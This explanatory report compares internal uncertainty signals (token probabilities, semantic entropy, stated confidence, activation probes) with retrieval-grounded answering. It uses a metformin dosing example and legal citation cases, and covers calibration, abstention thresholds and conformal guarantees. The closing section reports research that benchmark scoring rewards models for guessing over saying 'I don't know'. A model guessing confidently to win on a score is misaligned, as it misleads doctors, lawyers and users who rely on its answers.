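# Model factuality in medicine, law and science: internal signals compared with retrieval and tools

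## What are the two approaches, and what should a reliable answer provide?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a word. It learns from an enormous body of writing and stores much of what that writing says about drugs, statutes, proteins and other subjects. Some of what it stores is false or out of date, and it writes false sentences as fluently as true ones. A false statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination. Developers have two broad ways of reducing hallucinations. A self-contained approach judges or improves an answer using only the model. A retrieval-grounded approach gives the model outside documents, databases or other programs when it answers.

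An ordinary question from a diabetes clinic shows the difference. An adult in the UK with poor kidney function takes metformin tablets, the usual first drug for type 2 diabetes. The patient's eGFR, an estimate of how many millilitres the kidneys filter each minute, is 38, while a healthy figure is 90 or more. What is this patient's maximum daily dose of metformin?

Suppose a model answers twice. The first time it replies "1000 mg", and the software adds a confidence score of 94%. The second time it replies "1000 mg, in two or three doses" and links to section 4.2 of the official product label. This is a real label, emc's *Metformin 1000 mg*, on the UK's online compendium of medicines information. Its table sets the maximum daily dose at 3000 mg for an eGFR of 60 to 89, 2000 mg for 45 to 59 and 1000 mg for 30 to 44, and rules the drug out below 30. Both answers are right, but the doctor can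 check the second against the label.

### Where each answer comes from

The first answer is closed-book, meaning that the model had only the question and its own weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Whatever a model has stored in its weights, right or wrong, is its latent knowledge, which many papers call parametric knowledge. According to *Evolve* (2026), a paper on small language models, this knowledge is fixed when training ends, and nobody can update it selectively. A model may also fail to produce a fact it has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes the facts a model has encoded from those it can recall, and tests recall by changing the phrasing and direction of the question.

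The 94% is an internal signal, a quantity that software reads from the model and uses to predict whether an answer is wrong. The software might take the probability that the model gave to "1000" as the next piece of text. It might ask the question twenty times and count how often the same dose comes back (semantic entropy refines this by comparing the meanings of the answers). It might ask the model how sure it is. Or it might use a probe, a small classifier that engineers train on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. Developers can also train a model towards abstention, which means declining to answer or saying that it does not know. None of these methods looks up anything about metformin. They measure the model's state, in the hope that it tracks the truth. When it doesn't, the result can be a confident error, a wrong answer for which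 the internal signals show little or no doubt.

The second approach is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search component first selects passages from a document collection, either by matching keywords or by comparing numerical representations of meaning. The model then receives those passages in its prompt with the question and writes its answer. In the notation of *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026), a survey of such systems, a plain model computes P(y | x), the probability of an answer y given a question x. With retrieval it computes P(y | x, d), where d is the retrieved document. The model's weights still shape how it reads the document, and if its latent knowledge disagrees with the document, a situation called a knowledge conflict, the model may follow either one. *Verifiable Knowledge Expansion through Retrieval-Grounded Formal Concept Analysis* (2026) argues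 for RAG because people can inspect or update external evidence. When a dosing rule changes, for example, a librarian can replace a file without changing the model.

With tool use, the model can also call programs such as a search engine, a database, a calculator, a proof checker, or a citator (a legal service that tracks whether later courts have overruled a decision). If the clinic had only a blood creatinine result for this patient, the model could use a calculator to work out the eGFR from that result and the patient's age and sex, then search for the label.

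### Four properties of an answer

People often use "accurate", "grounded", "reliable" and "verifiable" as if they came to the same thing. Four properties need separate names.

A correct answer is true and answers the question. Here, it must be true for this drug, this patient, this country and today's date.

A claim is grounded if the source it cites supports it, misgrounded if the source does not, and ungrounded if it cites no source. These terms come from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a study of legal research tools that scored correctness and groundedness separately. Magesh and colleagues use "grounded" in a strict legal sense, which requires the claim to rest on law that actually governs the question. Computer scientists require only that the answer adhere to the documents supplied, whether or not those documents are good. This report uses the looser sense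 because it separates the four properties more clearly, so a grounded claim here is one that its source supports, even if the source is wrong. Magesh and colleagues also count a misgrounded answer as a hallucination even when the statement is true, which is defensible but broader than the usual meaning of "hallucination".

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Among answers given a 94% confidence score, about 94% should be right. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of any single answer.

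An answer is checkable if a user or an auditor can use the material provided with it to tell, with reasonable effort, whether it is right.

An answer can be correct without being grounded, and the reverse is also possible. Magesh and colleagues illustrate the first case by asking whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. When they wrote, the correct answer was "yes", and the case to cite was *Obergefell v. Hodges*. A tool that answers "yes" but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, the case about police warnings to suspects, is correct but misgrounded. Few lawyers would miss that error, but a similar one in medicine would be harder to notice. The emc site also has a label for prolonged-release metformin, with a table similar to the one for ordinary metformin. At an eGFR of 38, both labels give 1000 mg, so a system that cited the wrong label would have the right dose but an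 inapplicable source. At an eGFR of 75, the same mistake would matter, because the maximum is 2000 mg for prolonged-release tablets and 3000 mg for ordinary ones.

Conversely, an answer can copy its source faithfully and still be false. The undated NHS page *Metformin Use Reduction in Mild to Moderate Renal Impairment* describes a "recent" change to one brand's label, under which doctors must not give the drug to anyone with an eGFR below 45. That rule has since lapsed. A system that retrieved the page, summarised it perfectly and linked to it would give a fully grounded but false answer, telling the doctor to withhold metformin from a patient who is allowed 1000 mg a day.

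A well-calibrated model can still be wrong in a particular case. If a model gives 90% confidence to each of a hundred dosing answers and gets ninety right, it is perfectly calibrated, but ten patients have the wrong dose. A model that got all hundred right while giving 60% confidence to each would be badly calibrated but much more useful.

Whether an answer is correct is also a separate question from whether it can be checked. The first answer, a bare "1000 mg", is true but gives the doctor nothing to check. A reply of "2000 mg" with a link to the table in the label would be wrong, but a doctor who opened the link would see within seconds that the figure belongs to the row above. The wrong answer is arguably safer, but only if the doctor opens the link.

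A system can also be well grounded but poorly calibrated. It might always quote its sources faithfully and report 99% confidence in every answer, even though one source in ten is out of date. Its confidence reflects how well the answer matches the source but doesn't account for the chance that the source is out of date.

An answer can be hard to check even when its source supports it. The European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report* (2016) supports 1000 mg for this patient, but the support is on page 11 of 29, after several pages of blood concentrations. A link to the whole file would be a grounded citation, but hardly anyone would follow it up between appointments. By contrast, it takes only a moment to find that the *Miranda* citation is misgrounded.

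That leaves calibration and checkability. The 94% may be accurate over thousands of graded questions, but the doctor cannot tell that from one answer. An auditor could check it with a large enough set of similar questions whose answers are known. The doctor would then have to trust the auditor, and still would not know whether the answer for this patient is one of the 94 in 100 that are right or one of the six that are wrong.

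### Why medicine, law and science ask for more

Most of this would be unnecessary for a trivia question, but it matters more in medicine, law and science, first because mistakes there can do more harm. Metformin, for example, leaves the body through the kidneys. If they fail, the drug can build up, with a risk of lactic acidosis, a rare condition that kills many of those who develop it unless they are treated promptly. The opposite mistake is also harmful, because a patient who stops the drug needlessly loses its protection. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, add that small errors can cascade through connected medical concepts, and that patients often lack the expertise to assess the advice they get.

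Medical knowledge also changes, and sometimes reverses. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved metformin in the mid-1990s, it attached a warning based on creatinine, a waste product in the blood. *Metformin and Chronic Kidney Disease (CKD)*, a page from the US kidney and diabetes institute (NIDDK), says the warning applied to men at 1.5 mg/dL or above and to women at 1.4 or above. In 2016 the FDA switched to eGFR, an estimate of kidney function, and allowed patients with worse kidney function to take the drug. The European Union barred metformin for all patients with moderate kidney impairment in 2001, relaxed the rule for the leading brand in 2014 and, after EMA's *Metformin and metformin-containing medicines* (2016), relaxed it again for every product. KDIGO (2026), the international body that writes kidney guidelines, released a new draft on diabetes for comment this year,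 with a revised chapter on drug treatment. A model trained on text from these decades has probably learned several of the rules, and people have had more time to write about the older ones.

A reliable answer also needs authority, because content alone does not decide which of two clear documents written in good faith a doctor should follow. The table shows what six such documents prescribe for the same patient. Its entries for the three guidelines come from summaries in the EMA's assessment report, and the American entry comes from the FDA's (2016) safety announcement.

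| Document | Rule at an eGFR of 38 |
|---|---|
| UK label, May 2025 (emc) | At most 1000 mg a day |
| UK health service page, undated (NHS) | Do not use |
| US safety announcement, 2016 (FDA) | Starting not recommended; for patients already taking it, weigh benefits and risks; no ceiling listed |
| Norwegian national guideline, 2009 | Do not use (limit of 40) |
| French guideline, 2013 | Less than 1500 mg a day |
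| European kidney association guideline, 2015 | At most 850 to 1500 mg a day |

The right row depends on the patient's country, today's date and the source's legal force. The European Commission's decision of December 2016 bound every member state, which a professional guideline cannot do. Official rules can also conflict with research. Medicine Today's *How safe is metformin in stage 4 chronic kidney disease?* (2025) describes research in favour of continuing the drug below an eGFR of 30, where the American label forbids it. A system that answers from the research will disagree with one that answers from the label, even though each can cite its source correctly.

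In law, whether a source can be relied on depends mostly on its authority. A dissent, a repealed statute and a ruling from another state's court can all read like governing law. Magesh and colleagues observe that even text with similar wording from the right time and place may not apply if some special condition is missing. In science, a result is established by replication or proof, not by any official body. But retracting a paper does not change its text or remove what a model has already learned from it.

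Finally, someone has to answer for the result. Doctors sign prescriptions, researchers put their names on papers, and lawyers have a duty to supervise their work product, whatever software helped draft it. Courts have already sanctioned lawyers for filing invented cases, and citing the model's high confidence would not help a lawyer in that position. These professionals need grounds they can examine and explain to others, so a reliable answer should be checkable as well as correct.

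### The approaches in combination

"Self-contained" describes a method but seldom a whole product, because the same model can use either approach. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of factuality tests, examines models separately on what they hold in their parameters, on answering with a search tool and on keeping to a document they are given. A working system may use an internal signal to decide whether to search, or retrieve first and then score its confidence in the result. Models still use latent knowledge when they have documents. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* calls it essential for fluency, speed and integration across contexts, and without some of it a model could not read the label's table.

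*IRB* (2026), a paper on building factuality tests, sorts cases by whether the closed-book model is right and whether the retrieval is right. If both are right, the retrieval is redundant, though it still gives the doctor something to check. If both are wrong, the system has no correct source to draw on. The hard cases are those where only one is right. The system should follow the search result if the model has stored the old rule and the search returns the current label, but keep the stored rule if that rule is current and the search returns the old NHS page. In both cases the system sees a passage that contradicts its latent knowledge, so a fixed rule such as "always trust the document" will fail in one of them.

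Combining the two approaches also makes it harder to trace where an answer came from. *Evolve* argues that mixing stored and retrieved knowledge blurs the boundary between them, so nobody can audit the knowledge base separately from the model. This also makes attribution, the linking of a claim to the source it rests on, uncertain. A doctor who receives "1000 mg" with a link to the drug label can confirm that the label supports the dose, but can't tell from the link whether the model took the figure from the label or produced it from its weights and added the link afterwards.

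## How can a model's own signals show that an answer is doubtful?

The 94% could come from any of four internal signals: token probabilities, agreement among samples, stated confidence or probes. These differ in how much computation and access they need. Anyone can measure agreement by asking a model the same question ten times, but probes read the model's activations, so they require access to its weights.

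Researchers usually grade these signals by AUROC, the chance that a signal marks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. AUROC measures only ranking, not calibration. A model that reported 99% confidence in every right answer and 98% in every wrong one would have a perfect AUROC, but its percentages would be useless as estimates of the chance that an answer is right.

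### Token probabilities

A model writes in tokens, pieces of text that are often three or four characters long. Before each token it computes a probability for every token it could write next, and software can record the figure for the one it chose. The probability of a whole answer s to a question x is the product of these figures:

P(s | x) = P(s₁ | x) × P(s₂ | s₁, x) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂, x) × …

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its total probability is their product, 0.36. Each further token multiplies the total by another fraction, so almost any long answer looks improbable. Developers therefore tend to average the logarithms of the probabilities, which in this example is equivalent to a probability of 0.71 per token. A related measure is the entropy of the model's choice at each token, which is high when many continuations are about equally likely.

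The model produces these numbers as it writes the answer, so they take almost no extra computation. But the provider has to release them, and many companies that sell access to closed models do not.

A token can also be improbable for reasons unrelated to truth. A model that has the right dose firmly stored may split its probability among "1000 mg", "1 g" and "one gram a day", and the software will count the split as doubt. In long answers, averaging hides real doubt. A wrong dose may be a single token, and one token with a probability of 0.01 lowers the average log-probability of a 200-token answer by only about 0.02. Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Factual Generation of Large Language Models*, raise this objection to any score for a whole text that contains many facts. They wrote 77 requests for biographies of people who do not exist, such as "Albert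 Einstan", and propose splitting each reply into separate facts and scoring those.

### Agreement among samples

A model that makes up an answer will often make up a different one when asked again. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call such errors confabulations, meaning claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. In their example, a model is asked several times, in identical words, for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. It sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. Semantic entropy measures this kind of variation. Later work usually tests against this paper, published in *Nature*, rather than the group's earlier version from a machine learning conference.

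The software first puts the same question to the model ten times, with the randomness setting high enough for the answers to vary. It then sorts the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same cluster if each entails the other in the context of the question, as "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" do when someone has asked for the capital of France. A language model makes these entailment judgements (GPT-3.5 in the main experiments). The software compares each new answer with one member of every existing cluster, and starts a new cluster if none matches. Finally it computes the entropy over the clusters:

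H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of answers in each cluster. Suppose that ten answers to the metformin question fall into three meanings. Six give a maximum of 1000 mg a day, three give 2000 mg and one rules the drug out. Then

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural. If all ten answers agree, the only p is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the entropy is also 0. If all ten differ, the entropy reaches its maximum of ln 10, or 2.30. Without the sorting step, ten differently worded sentences that all gave 1000 mg would also score 2.30. The formula does not use the right answer, so six votes for 2000 mg and three for 1000 mg would give the same 0.90.

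This count-based version needs only the text of the answers, so it works on closed models. The standard version adds up the token probabilities of the answers in each cluster and rescales the totals so that they sum to 1. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform about equally well.

The main experiment tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions (trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google queries and school mathematics). The models answered without the reference passages that came with some of the questions, and GPT-4 marked each answer against a reference answer. Across the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy (computed without sorting answers by meaning), 0.698 for the model's judgement of its own answers, and 0.687 for a probe.

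An AUROC of 0.79 means that the signal still misorders about one pair in five, partly because the test counted every wrong answer, including kinds that semantic entropy cannot catch. According to the paper, the method targets arbitrary errors and does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception. A model that had stored the old metformin rule and repeated it ten times would have a semantic entropy of 0.

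Sorting answers by meaning can cause errors. In one of the paper's examples, the software treated answers that gave the exact date of a launch as disagreeing with answers that gave only the year. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post from the Oxford group behind the paper, describes the reverse mistake. When asked which organ encephalitis inflames, a model sometimes answered "brain" and sometimes "central nervous system", and the software counted the two as one answer. Dosing questions are prone to the first mistake. "1000 mg in two or three doses" entails "1000 mg", but not the reverse, so a strict test puts them in separate clusters and reports doubt about the dose even though every sample agrees on it.

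Semantic entropy takes more steps to apply to longer text. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on biographies of 21 little-known people, written by GPT-4. A language model broke each biography into single claims and, for each claim, wrote six questions it might answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three times, which meant eighteen extra answers per claim. Each claim's score was the average semantic entropy across its questions, with the original claim counted among the answers. Of the 150 claims, 45 were false, and the method picked them out better than asking GPT-4 whether each was likely to be true.

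For short answers, OATML estimates that the original method takes roughly ten times as much computation as a plain reply, and considers about five samples enough. The number of comparisons rises with disagreement, from nine for ten matching answers to 45 for ten different ones. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, regard ten samples per question as too computationally demanding for many practical uses. Their alternative updates a probability distribution over the clusters' shares after each sample, so that a few matching answers do not count as proof of total agreement. It also requires a meaning's probability to be at least the combined probability of the distinct sampled sentences that express it. Sampling stops once the estimate is precise enough, and hard questions receive more samples than easy ones. On average, the alternative needed 59%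 as many samples as the original method to match its AUROC.

### The model's judgement of its own answer

An even simpler method is to ask the model how sure it is. This works on any model that returns text, and including the request in the original prompt adds only a few tokens.

A second version asks the model to grade a finished answer and reads the probabilities behind its reply. *EpiCaR* (2026), a paper on training models to judge their own reasoning, asks whether the answer is correct and computes

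c = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

from the model's next-token probabilities, as *EpiCaR* (2026) sets out. This takes one more short call and needs access to the probabilities. In the version that Farquhar and colleagues tested, known as P(True), the model first sees a list of its own sampled answers and up to twenty worked examples with the correct verdicts.

A model's statements of confidence come from the same training as its other text and are not guaranteed to match its accuracy. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ConfidenceBench* on 15 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They wrote 200 private multiple-choice questions on spatial reasoning, calculation, the exact words of well-known books, and facts that no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model gave an answer and a probability from 0 to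 100% that it was right. The models were graded by Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. At a stated probability of 94%, a wrong answer scores 0.88 and a right one scores 0.004.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores (lower is better), at 0.103 each, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the fifteen models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time. Doing worse than that doesn't by itself show poor calibration, because the Brier score also depends on knowledge. A model that got 70% of the questions right and stated 70% every time would be perfectly calibrated but score 0.21. However, no perfectly calibrated model can score above 0.25,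 so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's 0.367 clearly shows poor calibration. Nearly all of its stated probabilities were either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, and it was most overconfident on the spatial and word-recall questions. None of the 200 questions tested medicine or law.

Training can make a model's stated confidence more reliable. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model that was rewarded for justified confidence and penalized for overconfident errors still made mistakes, but it gave most of them low confidence. The experimenters think the information was already in the model and that training helped the model put it into words. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an obstacle to this training. Reinforcement learning can only reward figures that the model produces, so if a model almost always writes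 95%, there are few alternatives to reward. The paper's remedy is to train the model first on examples with a wider range of figures.

For models that reason at length before answering, the meaning of a confidence estimate also depends on when it is collected. *CALIBER* (2026) collects one estimate before the reasoning and another after it. It trains the first to match the model's success rate over repeated attempts at the question, and the second to match whether this particular answer is right. If a product displays "94%", the user needs to know which of these it means.

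### Probes on activations

To build a probe, an engineer starts with questions whose answers are known. The model answers each one, software saves the activations, and a person or a program labels the answer right or wrong. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this with about a thousand questions from each of seven public datasets. It labeled multiple-choice and yes/no answers by comparing them with the answer key. For short written answers, another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, judged whether the reply matched the reference answer. Its judgments agreed with a human checker's on 94% to 98% of a sample. An older method, counting shared words, agreed with the human on only 55% of the science answers.

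A linear probe then computes

P(answer is right) = σ(w · f + b)

Here f is the list of activations, often several thousand numbers, and w holds one weight for each. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds the results and a constant b, and passes the sum through σ, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until right answers tend to score high and wrong ones low. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along it an answer's activations lie.

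More elaborate detectors have done little or no better than this simple one. Using paired examples on three models of about 7 billion parameters, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found that the signal consists almost entirely of a shift in average activations between true and hallucinated text. When they removed the direction of that shift, detection fell to chance. Plain logistic regression, which is the formula above, reached an AUROC of 0.952 and matched or beat twelve more elaborate designs. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) likewise found that a small neural network improved on a linear probe by at most 0.01. Srey and colleagues got most of the available performance with only 128 to 256 labels.

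Running a probe takes little extra computation, since the model computes the activations anyway. But it requires access to those activations, which only the company has for a closed model. An alternative is to feed the finished text to a second, open model and probe that instead. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports success in using such "observer" models to check answers against supplied documents, though each probe works with only one observer. When Srey and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to process claims generated by an 8-billion-parameter one, the best probe did about as well as the best probe on the larger model's own activations (0.69 in both cases, averaged over eight unfamiliar kinds of text). With Gemma as the second model, the best result was 0.64. Such a probe is closer to a second opinion from another closed-book model, since it no longer measures the state of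 the model that wrote the answer.

*Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, compares the four families on identical questions. The table gives its AUROC figures for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

| Signal | Needs | Extra cost per answer | Trivia | School science | Medical exam | Mixed-subject exam |
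|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Probabilities | Almost none | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Semantic entropy | Text only, in the count-based version | About ten times a plain answer | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Own judgement, P(True) | Probabilities | Sampled answers and one further call | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probe (SAPLMA, a small neural network) | Activations and labelled answers | Almost none after training | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

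The probe scores highest on trivia and science, and semantic entropy scores highest on the medical questions, but scores vary more between question sets than between signals. All four signals work fairly well on trivia, but on the mixed-subject exam only the probe does noticeably better than guessing, and not by much. A good AUROC on general knowledge is therefore weak evidence that a signal will work on a professional subject. Larger models may do better, particularly with P(True), which improved with model size in the experiments of Farquhar and colleagues.

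### Do probes work on new material?

Most published scores for probes come from test questions of the same kind as the training questions. Questions in a hospital or law firm would rarely match the training questions so closely, so performance on unfamiliar material matters more. *From Signals to Transfer* is the most careful study of this, because it varies one design choice at a time across 19 kinds of input to the probe. The table below shows the pattern for three of these inputs. The first column averages five models, and the other two are for Qwen-3-8B alone.

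| What the probe reads | Same dataset | New dataset, same question type | New question type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer activations | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Attention to the question compared with the model's own text | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Spread of activations across layers, plus token entropy | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

A probe trained on trivia loses little of its value on science questions that also require a short written answer. On yes/no or multiple-choice questions, the strongest probes lose most of their value, while a probe that uses a cruder summary and looked mediocre at first holds up. Srey and colleagues suggest that the raw activations carry details of the task, which the probe learns along with the signal. A probe's score on familiar questions was therefore a poor basis for choosing one here. The ranking of the inputs changed on a second model, Gemma 3 12B, so the ranking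 in the table doesn't hold for every model.

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, looked at changes of subject. Their classifiers read a small set of individual neurons, fewer than 0.1% of the total in one part of the network, whose activity predicts errors. They trained one classifier on each of six areas, including law and science, and tested each on all six, using five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Within an area the average AUROC was 0.783, and across areas it was 0.563. A classifier trained on general knowledge scored 0.86 at home, 0.58 on law and 0.60 on science. Some transfers went below 0.5. One trained on law scored 0.256 on moral questions in one of the models, so it was systematically flagging the right answers. (Some of these tests used very few questions, as few as 26, and single figures deserve caution.)

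Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination has different mechanisms in different fields. Their design does not quite establish this, because the six fields also differ in format. For example, the financial questions ask for the sentiment of a sentence, and the code questions ask whether a program is vulnerable. Transfer was best between law and science, at about 0.7 in both directions, which they attribute to a shared style of structured reasoning. But both of those tests were multiple-choice, and question type mattered a lot in Srey and colleagues' results, so the shared format is at least as good an explanation.

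The geometry of a linear probe explains both kinds of failure. If right and wrong answers in a new task differ on average by a vector d, the probe's raw scores for them differ on average by w · d, where w is the probe's weight vector. If d is perpendicular to w, this difference is zero, and the probe does little better than guessing, even if the model clearly separates right from wrong answers. If d points the opposite way from w, the probe ranks answers backwards. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports the perpendicular case for a range of tasks. Adding the word "not" can be enough to cause the reversed case. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones. In layers 4 to 10 the AUROC fell to about 0, meaning that the probes scored nearly all false statements above true ones.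 Probes on middle layers did not have this problem.

Other researchers have found directions that work across many domains. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) argues that both findings are correct, because a model can have some truth-related directions that many domains share and others that are specific to one. A general direction may well exist, but ordinary training on a few datasets does not reliably find it. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026), neither a linear probe nor the paper's improved version did well when trained on two question sets and tested on a third.

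Doubtful claims are even harder to detect in long answers. Srey and colleagues trained probes on their short benchmark answers and applied them to single claims from longer texts about people, books, cities, inventions and other topics. On text by Qwen-3-8B, the best probe averaged 0.69 over eight kinds of topic. Semantic entropy with five samples scored 0.67, and simple token entropy, which needs neither training nor extra samples, scored 0.68. On the other two models, the best probe and the best untrained method were also within about 0.01 of each other. Training on long text helped only when the test text was similar. A probe fitted to 256 claims from biographies scored 0.78 on similar biographies and 0.62 on other texts. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) uses more training data, about 25,000 labelled samples that mix long and short answers,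 and scores each named entity separately so that a reader can see which name or date is in doubt.

### What the labels bring in

A trained probe looks nothing up when it runs, but its training depends on answers that an answer key, a human checker or another model has marked right or wrong. The weights w are fitted to those labels. If the key for a set of dosing questions predates the change in the metformin rules, training will push the probe to give high scores to answers that follow the old rule.

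The same applies, to a lesser degree, to P(True), which uses worked examples, and to any model that has learned to state its confidence from graded answers. Semantic entropy uses no graded answers. It uses a second model, but only to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, not whether either is true. A developer still needs some graded questions to set the cut-off that determines whether the model should answer or abstain at an entropy of, say, 0.90.

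An auditor should therefore ask where the labels came from. In the long-answer tests of Srey and colleagues, the labelling model, GPT-5.4-Mini, had reference evidence for only one of the nine groups of text. It judged the claims in the other eight without such evidence, and the researchers checked samples from two of those eight against human judgement. For the remaining six, an AUROC of 0.69 measures how well a probe on one model predicts the verdicts another model gave without reference evidence.

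## How does a model decide whether to answer or decline?

To turn an internal signal into a decision, a developer picks a threshold. If the confidence score for an answer reaches the threshold, the software shows the answer, and otherwise it replies that it does not know. (With semantic entropy, where a high number means doubt, the comparison runs the other way.) Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers. Selective risk is the error rate among the answers it gives:

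selective risk = wrong answers given / all answers given

Suppose a hospital pharmacist grades a model's answers to 100 dosing questions and finds that 84 are right. The table uses invented figures to show what would happen at four thresholds.

| Threshold | Answers given | Wrong answers given | Right answers withheld | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 1 | 45 | 40% | 2.5% |
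| 80% | 70 | 4 | 18 | 70% | 5.7% |
| 60% | 90 | 10 | 4 | 90% | 11.1% |
| None | 100 | 16 | 0 | 100% | 16% |

Raising the threshold from 80% to 95% prevents three wrong answers but also withholds 27 right ones. This is worth doing only if a wrong dose does more than nine times as much harm as a right answer does good. That may well be the case if the doctor can find the dose on the label in a minute when the system declines.

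How much coverage a model loses to reduce its selective risk depends on how well the signal ranks right answers above wrong ones, which AUROC measures. With an AUROC of 0.5, a higher threshold would remove right and wrong answers in equal proportion, so coverage would fall and selective risk would stay at about 16%. Even a good signal leaves some confident errors, such as the one wrong answer with confidence above 95% in the table.

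### Thresholds with a guarantee

The table describes questions that the pharmacist has already graded. Conformal methods, a family of statistical techniques, use such questions to make a promise about the next one. One of them, conformal risk control, caps the chance that the system will give a wrong answer to a new question. If the hospital wants a cap of 5%, the software chooses the lowest threshold at which

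(wrong answers given + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 0.05

where n is the number of graded questions. A threshold of 80% passes, because (4 + 1)/101 is 4.95%. A threshold of 60% fails, at 10.9%. The extra 1 stands for the new question. If it comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to be any of the 101, and the formula assumes the worst about it. Nothing here depends on how the model works or whether its confidence is calibrated, so the method is valid with any signal.

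A guarantee that caps errors at 5% can hold even if the signal used to decide when to answer is no better than chance, because the 5% is a share of all questions, including those the system declines. With such a signal, the software could meet the cap by answering about a quarter of the questions, and 16% of its answers would still be wrong. The cap may therefore mean little to a doctor. A hospital that wants to limit selective risk, the error rate among the questions the system answers, needs a different calculation and usually more data. For example, four errors in 70 answers are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true error rate of nearly 13%.

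The guarantee also covers only the average over all kinds of question. If the system gives wrong answers to 3% of routine questions and 20% of questions about kidney patients, and one question in ten concerns a kidney patient, the overall rate is 4.7%, which is within the 5% cap. The hospital could set a separate threshold for kidney patients, but with the same cap it would need at least 19 graded questions about them, all free of wrong answers, before the system could answer any under the formula.

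Other conformal methods return a set of answers. For a multiple-choice question, the software keeps every option whose probability passes a cut-off, which is set so that the right option is included at least, say, 90% of the time. A set containing both "1000 mg" and "2000 mg" would be a reason to decline. But the 90% is an average over sets of all sizes, so sets with a single option may be right less often.

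All these guarantees assume that the new questions resemble the graded ones closely enough that shuffling the two sets together would make no statistical difference. The assumption fails if the hospital opens a kidney clinic and the questions get harder. It also fails when the rules change. If the pharmacist graded the answers under the old metformin rule, the threshold limits disagreement with that rule, and the software would keep letting the old doses through. The hospital would find out only by grading answers to new questions against the new label.

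### Why models guess

In the examples so far, separate software applies the threshold. In the chatbots most people use, the model itself writes either an answer or "I don't know", and its training determines which. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) from OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that this training favours guessing. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

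Some errors of this kind begin in pretraining, the first stage of a model's training. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not memorized. By Kalai and colleagues' analysis, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. Later training could teach it to decline those questions, but according to the paper, the tests developers use to compare models make this hard.

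Most of those tests award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, and declining earns none, so guessing is the better strategy whenever p is above 0. A model that answers "I don't know" whenever it is uncertain would therefore score lower than an otherwise identical model that always guesses. Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, though its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

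Their remedy is to change the marking and to state the new rule in each question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

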